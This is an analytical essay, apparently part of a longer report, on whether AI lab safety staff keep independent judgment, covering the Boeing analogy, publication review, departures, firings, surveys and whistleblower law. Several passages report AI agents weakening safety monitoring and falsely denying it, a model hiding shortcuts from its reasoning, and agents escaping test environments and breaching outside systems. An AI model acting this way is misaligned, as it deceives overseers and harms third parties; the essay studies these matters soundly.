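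CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern* describes one Boeing engineer who told the FAA about having to "have a sit down with a manager" to explain why they couldn't approve something. The engineer said the company then looked for someone else in the unit to approve it. In response to the FAA's letter, Boeing said it took these matters very seriously and was working to protect the engineers' independence. In 2021 it agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure at its South Carolina site. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years instead of the usual five, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*.

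The expert panel ordered by Congress read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. By then Boeing had separated the management of the delegated engineers from its design teams and business units. The panel found that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. Boeing could still punish an engineer through salary or furlough rankings. The supervisors who controlled engineers' pay and careers also took part in annual audits of the work those engineers did for the FAA.

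Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to their old ones, so for them the change was mainly formal. The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether the reforms worked, but Boeing did not supply any. The panel calculated that product safety had determined only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. The problem extended to the FAA, whose managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegated engineers and the FAA's own oversight staff, without consulting either.

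FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. But pressure on the wider workforce persisted. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that in a May 2024 survey, only 47% of responding Boeing employees agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards.

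All this is good evidence that an employer can put pressure on its own safety experts even when the law requires them to be independent, but much weaker evidence about what they conclude. Engineers complain of pressure when they notice that their own verdict differs from the one the company wants, so an engineer whose judgment had drifted toward the company's would report none. If fewer people report pressure, it could therefore mean that Boeing protects them better or that more of them have come to agree with it. The FAA could find out which by having its own engineers review a sample of the same designs without knowing what Boeing's engineers had decided.

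Lab safety staff test models as ordinary employees. They lack an important protection that these engineers have, because no regulator has asked them to act on its behalf.

### Which dangers AI labs study

AI labs may also influence what the public learns by choosing which questions to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 dealt with safety or reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

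The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that appear once people use a product, such as bad medical or financial advice, misinformation, persuasion and copyright violations. They found 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%). When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution with a share of it.

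Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain part of this gap, because a company has little reason to publicise harms for which customers could sue it. Their counts give this explanation mixed support. The table divides some of these counts by each group's total number of generative AI papers, which is 3,578 for universities and 1,527 for companies.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
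|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Persuasion, addiction and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |

Companies studied misinformation less than universities did, but gave twice as much attention as universities to false statements and coding errors. This still fits a commercial explanation, since customers will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. The figures on persuasion and addiction fit it less well, because universities neglected these topics almost as much as companies did, even though findings on them might embarrass a company most. No paper from either group covered addiction to AI systems or relationships with them.

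Strauss and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the researchers' beliefs. People who took their jobs because they fear a catastrophe will naturally study how to control very capable models rather than how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager. They would probably make the same choice at a university. In that case the gap would exist because of who joins the labs, not because the employer changed anyone's mind. A company may still find it convenient to hire people who worry mainly about future models instead of the product it is selling now.

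The counts are an imperfect measure of neglect. They stop in March 2025 and leave out system cards, in which companies report their tests of new models and discuss risks such as persuasion. They also cover only what companies published, and a company may have carefully studied a topic that looks neglected but kept the work private.

### Who decides what gets published

Strauss and colleagues found signs that publishing fell across the field between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. DeepMind may have published less partly because it had moved from pure research to building Google's Gemini models. But Heikkilä and Morris reported in the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had also made publishing harder. Staff needed more approvals, and papers on generative AI that the company considered strategically important could be delayed by six months.

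One employee told the newspaper that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper that made Gemini look less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, for fear of seeming hostile. The company replied that its updated policies would still allow its teams to publish and contribute to wider research. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security vulnerabilities.

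If the employee was right, the company was avoiding trouble in general, not just hiding its own faults. The public would lose the information either way. The researchers who wrote these papers evidently had not changed their conclusions to suit the employer, which suggests that publication review can bias what a lab says even when its scientists are unbiased. Review might eventually affect the scientists too, since someone who has had two papers blocked may choose a safer topic for the third, and may in time find the safer topics more interesting.

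OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its economic research. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had become more reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do, and that two members of the research team had left. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI.

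OpenAI said that the team did rigorous work on the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid difficult subjects. He said that since it was putting the technology into the world, it should work on solutions as well as describe problems. This is a reasonable aim for a company, but it could delay bad news indefinitely, because some problems have no solution yet and those may be the ones the public most urgently needs to hear about. The reports about both companies rely heavily on a few insiders, and outsiders cannot compare the published papers with the unpublished ones.

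### Unflattering results that labs publish

Labs do publish findings that make them look bad. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. A few days later, according to ABC News, it described two more in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

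The same month, Google described one of its own mistakes in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During a training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text the model produces while working through a problem. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning could have thought the problem was nearly solved.

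The Google case is decent evidence of independent judgment. The researchers could have stopped at the 61% fall and reported it as a success, but they looked for shortcuts that the model had not mentioned and published a result showing that their own training had gone wrong.

Publishing the error also had few downsides for Google. Google used it to explain why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so the account supports its existing policy. The same document included more reassuring findings, such as that Gemini 4 Argon had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to induce sabotage. A customer who read the whole document might well have trusted Google more afterwards.

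OpenAI's admission that it couldn't explain its agents' behaviour is harder to attribute to marketing, since businesses buying an agent presumably want its maker to understand it. But some incidents affect other organisations and are likely to become public anyway, so a company may gain by describing them first. Disclosure can also come late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

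A disclosure can be both sincere and useful to the company. The researcher who writes it may want to warn other labs, while the executive who approves it may want to reassure regulators. These motives lead to different decisions only when publication would clearly hurt the business. If labs publish bad news only when it suits them, their disclosures will probably mostly concern problems that they have already fixed or that affect every company. Few will report that the lab's model is more dangerous than a competitor's, which is the kind of finding that Google DeepMind allegedly blocked.

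The number of disclosures is not very informative either, because it doesn't show how many cases went unreported. Published drug trials can mislead for the same reason. Disclosing nineteen cases would be impressively candid if OpenAI knew of twenty, but much less so if it knew of two hundred.

### How to isolate the employer's influence

Lab staff chose their employers and know more than outside researchers do, so simply comparing the two groups' opinions will not show how the employer has affected anyone's judgment. Spamann notes that practising lawyers' predictions also tend to favour their own side, but that the lawyers may have chosen that side because they already agreed with it.

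A better study would give lab safety staff and equally skilled outsiders the same test results from several labs' models and ask whether each model was safe to release. Researchers could remove anything that identified the model, then randomly label each set of results as coming from the staff member's own employer or from a competitor. Outsiders would see the same labels.

Suppose lab staff approve 70% of the files labelled as their employer's and 55% of those labelled as a competitor's, while outsiders approve 50% under either label. If the labels were assigned at random, the 15-point difference among lab staff comes from whose model they think it is. Part of that difference might be justified if they know their employer has good safeguards that the file doesn't mention, so the files would have to describe the safeguards too. The five-point gap between lab staff and outsiders on files labelled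 as a competitor's could come from experience, the kind of people who take lab jobs, or an interest that all the labs share in thinking that models are safe enough to sell.

Giving the same test to people before and after they joined a lab, and to people who had turned down an offer, would help to separate these last explanations. If both groups started at 50% and only those who joined became more lenient, selection could not explain the change. Greater knowledge still could, unless their leniency was strongest where it suited the employer.

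One practical obstacle is that safety staff may recognise their own company's model from a few lines of its output. Another is that labs would have to give competitors embarrassing test results. Using models no longer on sale would make the labs more willing, but it would also lower the stakes and perhaps reduce the bias.

The employer's influence on the choice of topics would be easier to study, because much of the evidence is already public. Strauss and colleagues note that academics constantly move to corporate labs and back. Researchers could compare what these people published before, during and after their time at a lab with the work of similar colleagues who stayed at a university. If someone stopped writing about misinformation when they joined a company and resumed when they left, the employer would be a more likely explanation than a change of interests. If their contracts allow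 it, people who have returned to a university could also say which studies they did at the lab but never published.

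## What lab staff have done when they disagreed

Until somebody runs studies like these, the most direct evidence about lab staff is how they have behaved when they thought their employer was wrong. Most known cases are resignations, but there are also a few dismissals and a few public statements by people who kept their jobs.

### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In July 2023, OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote in a public post that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do, but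 OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike could continue his research at Anthropic, but OpenAI lost a senior advocate for it.

Leike left the same week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that staff had only nine days to test the model's safety, according to people who knew about the launch. By August, around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left.

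Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, could not speak for all the safety researchers who had left, but he told Fortune (2024) he suspected they shared his belief that the company was fairly close to building AGI and was not ready for it. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks, and that this discouraged people from trying to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

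Miles Brundage left OpenAI that October. He wanted to be less biased, and he objected that the company had increasingly limited what he could say in published research. OpenAI disbanded the team he led and moved its members elsewhere, but the parting was friendly. The company praised his plans and offered him money, computing credits and early access to its models for his independent work. Meyer reports that Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because accepting might compromise his independence or seem to do so.

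Brundage also expected to be more persuasive from outside, since people often dismiss warnings from the industry as hype. Hirschman distinguished between voice (objecting) and exit (leaving), but a researcher whose employer reviews every paper may have to leave in order to object in public. After leaving, the researcher can no longer see unreleased models, and if the lab offered early access, the researcher would again depend on it to some degree.

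### Departures in February 2026

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* grouped together several people who left frontier labs within about a week in February 2026, though their reasons for leaving had little in common.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page public letter and planned to study poetry. He was worried about several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and wrote that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". He named no decision that Anthropic could have reversed, so it is hard to say how the company could have answered his concerns.

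Sharma's experience gives the critics of lab jobs some support, because he felt this pressure at the lab with the strongest reputation for safety. But he noticed the pressure and left, and the critics worry most about people who stop noticing it.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in the *New York Times* over the company's introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. People have told ChatGPT very private things, and she feared that OpenAI would follow the same path as Facebook. OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the answers. Hitzig thought the company would soon break these promises, because advertising income would give it a strong incentive to override its own rules, but she did not accuse it of having done so already.

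Her resignation did not stop the advertisements, but anyone can check her forecast later. She will have been right about the incentive if the answers start to favour advertisers, and too pessimistic if OpenAI still keeps its promises after several years of needing the money.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January, but this only became public in February. She had opposed a planned adult mode that would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, and had raised concerns about the safeguards against child exploitation. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

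The timing is suspicious, but it does not show that her objections caused the dismissal. An outsider would want to know whether anyone had complained about her before she opposed the feature, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints about executives who supported it. If her account is right, she objected internally, as companies usually ask worried employees to do, and was fired for it. Outsiders might never have heard of her objections if she had kept her job.

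In the same week, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, created in 2024 to keep the company's work on AGI true to its founding aim of benefiting humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was wrapping up, and he became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI had already broken up the Superalignment team and Brundage's team. The disputed report that it had disbanded its preparedness team followed that summer.

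When a company reorganises a team, members who share a concern lose a place to discuss it and a manager whose job is to argue for it. This can weaken their objection even if the company fires no one and doesn't intend that effect. The company may have good reasons for reorganising, and the members may do the same work elsewhere.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

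This account is third-hand. The *New York Times* reported the warnings, a group of House Democrats cited the newspaper in a letter to Altman, and Constantin (2026) described the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter about its security.

If the account is accurate, it is among the best evidence that safety staff are honest but do not make the final decisions. The two employees identified a specific weakness in good time and told people who could fix it, but the lab put its release schedule first.

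The breach also looks different because two people had already told executives that the monitoring was inadequate. The engineers' failure to understand the strange traffic in May looked like a simple misjudgment, but better monitoring might have made the traffic easier to interpret.

In late October, OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the employees were right and that the problem was fixable. But a replay is an easy test, because the people who built the monitors knew what had happened. The monitors' value also depends on how many false alarms they produce, since a monitor that raises alarms constantly will catch almost any breach.

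The pause after the breach covered training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, according to the lawmakers. That is a far bigger change than the two employees seem to have asked for, but it happened only because of the breach.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years as a pretraining researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He was helping to make models more capable, so his resignation is not a case of safety staff speaking up.

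Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. According to Stanciuc, he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. He said he was leaving the industry.

He did not report any wrongdoing, though headlines called him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected competitive pressure to lead to corners being cut and steps skipped in the future. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. This is useful testimony about how lab staff can persuade one another, though it comes from one person who had been there four months.

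He left before any of his shares vested, so, as he pointed out, he had no direct financial interest in Anthropic's success. He still held shares in OpenAI, which might gain from a rival's embarrassment, but this is a weak reason to doubt him because he criticised both companies in the same post.

Other researchers, particularly from Google, had also resigned over safety, but Axios notes that they had worked there for years and presumably left after their shares vested. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind over its military sales, explained his reasons in public, which many people who leave a lab never do.

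Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right, since people can give up a great deal for a mistaken forecast.

Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

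Anthropic's leaders also talk about catastrophe, so an employee who does the same is not really defying them. Hubinger's remark about the lack of progress was more critical of his employer, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. But neither he nor Marks asked Anthropic to cancel a model or reverse a decision. In a *New Yorker* profile earlier in the year, another Anthropic researcher admitted to often wondering whether "maybe we should just stop". Staff there can evidently express grave doubts about the whole project, but these examples don't show whether they could publicly oppose an imminent release.

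Neither company immediately answered requests for comment, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Within days, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. It addressed many of Coxon's concerns, whether or not Amodei meant it as a reply. On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

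Some of these changes could have happened without Coxon. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. NPR reports that the Hugging Face breach contributed to Coxon's decision to resign, and the same incidents may well have influenced the executives.

His effect on public attention is easier to see. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI.

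Solender found no sign that the House's Republican leaders considered legislation urgent, and the House had only four more days in session before the November elections. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. A researcher who resigns to be heard can therefore reach a very large audience without persuading the few legislators who control the House's agenda.

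### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

The three people OpenAI dismissed that autumn all worked on safety. Tomek Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation, and on commitments by several companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. According to the three, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety can catch up. The July letter from lab employees used the term, and Amodei later used it too.

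The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. A week later, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. The table compares their account, including their social media posts, with the company's.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did they lose their jobs? | They put safety before the company's short-term interests, and the stated reasons were a pretext | They broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, more than once |
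| Did they share secrets? | Never with anyone outside; Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material | They mishandled sensitive information, and not only in work with an outside evaluator |
| Did it punish them for speaking out? | Yes, and colleagues are now afraid to speak | No, it does not dismiss people for raising concerns |
| Should outside evaluators keep their access? | Yes, but the firings may become an excuse to reduce it | Yes, it "strongly" agrees with their recommendations |

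Both sides say they want outside evaluators inside the company and models that people can monitor. OpenAI brought in METR and let it and Redwood Research, another outside group, examine internal records. Korbak's job involved talking to METR.

The researchers say they were each given a different reason. Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang says the company objected to her accessing an executive's email. She says it had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

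Either an investigation that found three separate violations or a decision to get rid of three people followed by a search for reasons would produce this pattern. Knowing what prompted the investigation would help show which explanation is right. An article in The Information on 1 September about concerns over monitoring Astra, OpenAI's latest model, may have prompted it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three deny leaking those concerns.

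OpenAI's statements about METR are also hard to reconcile. Its reply to Fortune did not connect the firings with METR. But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the fired employees' work with an outside evaluator, which seems to imply that some of the mishandling did concern that work.

According to Constantin, OpenAI fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are useful to people leaking secrets, but also to people who value their privacy. Redwood was also helping with the investigation, so talking to its staff was not suspicious in itself. If the messages are gone, neither side can use them to prove its case.

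OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled or which rules they broke. Outsiders don't know whether colleagues had done the same things and kept their jobs. The company had fired people over alleged leaks before, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. That history could mean that it enforces secrecy consistently, or that it uses secrecy rules as a convenient way to remove critics. It would be more revealing to compare these cases with how the company treated employees who leaked flattering information.

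An employer may have legal reasons for not discussing former staff in detail. But without details, their colleagues cannot tell what to avoid, and cautious ones may stay away from all outside safety groups, including those the company has invited in.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Casar sent OpenAI eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked the company to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Their letter called the three "apparent whistleblowers", though the researchers say they never passed on anything confidential and were just doing their jobs.

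If the researchers' account is right, three people kept their independent judgment while working at a lab, and the lab removed them for it. That would show that the job doesn't always erode independent judgment, but it would also discourage anyone hoping to improve a lab from within. If OpenAI's account is right, the case is mainly about security rules and provides little evidence of how the company treats dissent.

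### Cases that outsiders never hear about

All these cases became known because somebody disclosed them. Employees who kept a serious concern to themselves are missing from the record, as are most of those who raised one privately. The number of public cases is therefore a very poor measure of how common disagreement is. Six public objections in a year could mean twelve in total if half of all objectors go public, or three hundred if one in fifty does.

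About half of the people who signed a 2024 open letter on the right to warn about AI risks did so anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Nobody knows how many more people agreed but were afraid to sign even anonymously.

The public record also over-represents warnings that turned out to be right. Outsiders know about the two employees who criticised monitoring at OpenAI because OpenAI's agents later broke into another company. If nothing had gone wrong, their complaint would probably never have become public. For all outsiders know, executives rejected twenty other warnings that year and were right nineteen times. This does not excuse ignoring a good warning, but it makes the executives' judgment harder to assess from the cases that reach the newspapers.

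Other parts of the record make dissent look more common than it was. During the February departures, two co-founders of xAI, another frontier lab, also left with friendly farewells and no stated safety complaint, yet their names appeared alongside Sharma's and Hitzig's. Andrea Vallone, who headed OpenAI's safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, moved to Anthropic, as TechBriefly (2026) reported. She may have been unhappy with OpenAI, or Anthropic may have offered her a better job. Labs ordinarily compete for staff, so counting every safety researcher who changes employer as a protester would overstate dissent.

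Resignations are especially easy to misread over time, because each one removes a dissenter from the staff. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 100 safety staff, 40 of whom are seriously worried about its direction. Every year, a quarter of the worried staff resign in public, nobody else leaves, and one in ten of the replacements is worried.

| Year | Worried staff at the start | Public resignations | Worried staff at the end |
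|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 31 |
| 2 | 31 | about 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | about 19 |

Resignations at a lab could fall by 40% in two years because it has fewer worried employees, even if its behaviour has not changed and each worried employee is as likely to resign as before. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the lab had listened to its critics.

Conversely, a lab that attracts worried people from its competitors may have more public dissent each year because it keeps hiring dissenters, even if it treats them well. This could explain some of the frankness at Anthropic, which has recruited several safety researchers from OpenAI. A fair comparison of the two companies would require knowing how many worried people each employs and how many of them speak out.

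### What staff surveys could add

The obvious way to learn whether safety staff face pressure or retaliation is to ask them. Boeing and its regulator have run surveys that asked the engineers who certify aircraft about both, and some of the results became public. Frontier labs do not appear to have published comparable results for their safety staff, though they may well have asked, since large companies often survey their employees.

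The July letter on slowing AI development is the nearest thing to a count of lab staff who disagreed. Even if all of its roughly 1,200 signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about 23% of that company's staff. The share of staff who signed across the companies must be much smaller.

But this figure doesn't measure the proportion of staff who are worried. Some employees who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, while others may have been afraid to sign, too busy, or unaware of it. Many employees work in jobs such as sales and may never have formed an opinion about how fast AI should advance.

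About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had reportedly left by August 2024, a high proportion for a few months. This figure has a clearer denominator because it covers only safety staff. But it combines people who left in protest with people who left for other reasons, and it doesn't show what those who stayed thought.

A handful of public cases can't show whether a lab's safety staff mostly keep quiet about their concerns or raise them without effect. A useful survey would ask everyone on the safety staff whether they had a serious concern in the past year, whether they told someone who could act on it, and whether anything changed. If 80 out of 200 people had a concern, 70 of them raised it, and 5 saw a change, the main problem would be the staff's lack of authority. If only 10 of the 80 raised their concern and 8 of those saw a change, managers would look fairly responsive, and the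 main problem would be that most people with concerns didn't raise them.

Staff would have to trust that nobody could identify them, which is hard on a team of seven. A method that survey researchers use for sensitive questions would help. Each person privately flips a coin before answering a question such as "Did you hold back a serious safety concern this year?" Those who get heads answer yes whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. A manager who saw someone's yes could not tell whether it came from the coin.

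The overall result is still informative. If 65% of the answers are yes, about 50 percentage points come from people who got heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 30% of that half held something back. This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 100 respondents, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 11% to 49%. With 1,200 respondents, about as many as signed the July letter, it would be roughly 5 points.

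The survey should also include former employees, or it would miss the people who felt strongly enough to leave. An outside organisation would have to run it and be free to publish the results, because a lab could withhold embarrassing ones.

As with the Boeing surveys, staff whose judgment had drifted towards the company's would have no concerns to report. The survey would therefore work best alongside a test of how staff judge results from different labs.

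## Rules and arrangements meant to protect independence

Surveys can show that safety staff are holding back, and laws and contracts can make it somewhat safer for them to speak by banning retaliation and agreements that silence people. Other measures are meant to get warnings to someone with the power to act. Neither kind of measure helps testers who have persuaded themselves that a flaw isn't real, so a lab may also need outside reviewers or a different way of paying its staff.

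### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, according to Time, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, they argued, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked the companies for four commitments:

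- not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with vested shares or other vested benefits
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns with the public and with those same bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

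Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed under his own name and said he had nothing in particular to warn about. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

The fourth request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected that it would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit. He said that labs had long let employees worry about AI in public, provided they kept the company's secrets, and that if this trust broke down, product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. The objection is serious because safety staff who are kept out of those meetings will learn of fewer risks to warn about. The signatories had partly anticipated it by accepting that once a proper anonymous process existed, people should try it first. A lab that granted the second request would therefore rarely have to worry about the fourth.

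### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written to protect AI safety staff who speak up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised the state that clear whistleblower protections would reveal more than companies disclose voluntarily.

Any employee in California can already report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or to a manager. SB 53 expands what employees of AI companies can report by placing new legal duties on those companies. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees can now correct their company's false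 statements about its safety framework, but only by telling the authorities.

SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger that breaks no law. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not use a contract to stop them from telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate.

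Most safety staff probably qualify, but the institute thinks a court may have to decide how broadly the definition applies. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed it. The definition excludes contractors, although labs often hire them to test models.

If a lab fires a tester who wrote to the attorney general, the tester must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the tester anyway. This demanding standard helps the tester most when the lab gives an unrelated reason that outsiders cannot check. The court can also block the dismissal while the case continues. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the firing would frighten colleagues into silence.

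The state's own penalty for retaliation is much weaker, a fine of up to $10,000, or 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". A company that breaks its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million, a hundred times the maximum for punishing the employee who reported it, although the employee can also sue for damages.

Employees may not know whether the law applies to their company. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and companies do not always publish how many they used. In January 2026, the institute could identify only OpenAI and xAI as covered, and only OpenAI as a large developer.

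### Dangers that break no law

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

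The table applies this definition to some concerns that safety staff might want to report to the attorney general. In all but the first, the lab has broken no law.

| What the employee believes | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|
| The lab lied about its tests for help with biological weapons | Yes, and it would protect any other employee too |
| The model gives expert help with a weapon that could kill thousands | Yes, if the employee is "covered" |
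| A criminal could direct the model to carry out a huge cyberattack | Probably not, because a human would be in charge |
| The model's bad medical advice could kill hundreds of people over several years | Probably not, because the deaths would be separate incidents |
| The lab is making models more capable faster than it can make them safe | Probably not, because the danger is too general |

Even in the second case, the employee has to estimate the harm before knowing whether the law protects them. The institute fears that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting, since the risks of AI are new and hard to quantify. It also notes that New York already protects employees who warn of serious harm to even one person.

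The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would remove the threshold of 50 people. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Federal employees have had protection on similar terms for decades.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might break out of their test environment and told a government body. They think it is unclear whether existing law would protect that person. The bill probably would, but it might not protect someone whose concern is that "the industry is moving too fast" (the last concern in the table), because that is not a specific danger. Jacob Coxon had a similar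 concern when he left Anthropic.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December 2026, and none of these proposals appears to have become law.

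Congress could also weaken the whistleblower protection that SB 53 gives staff. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's whistleblower rules survived.

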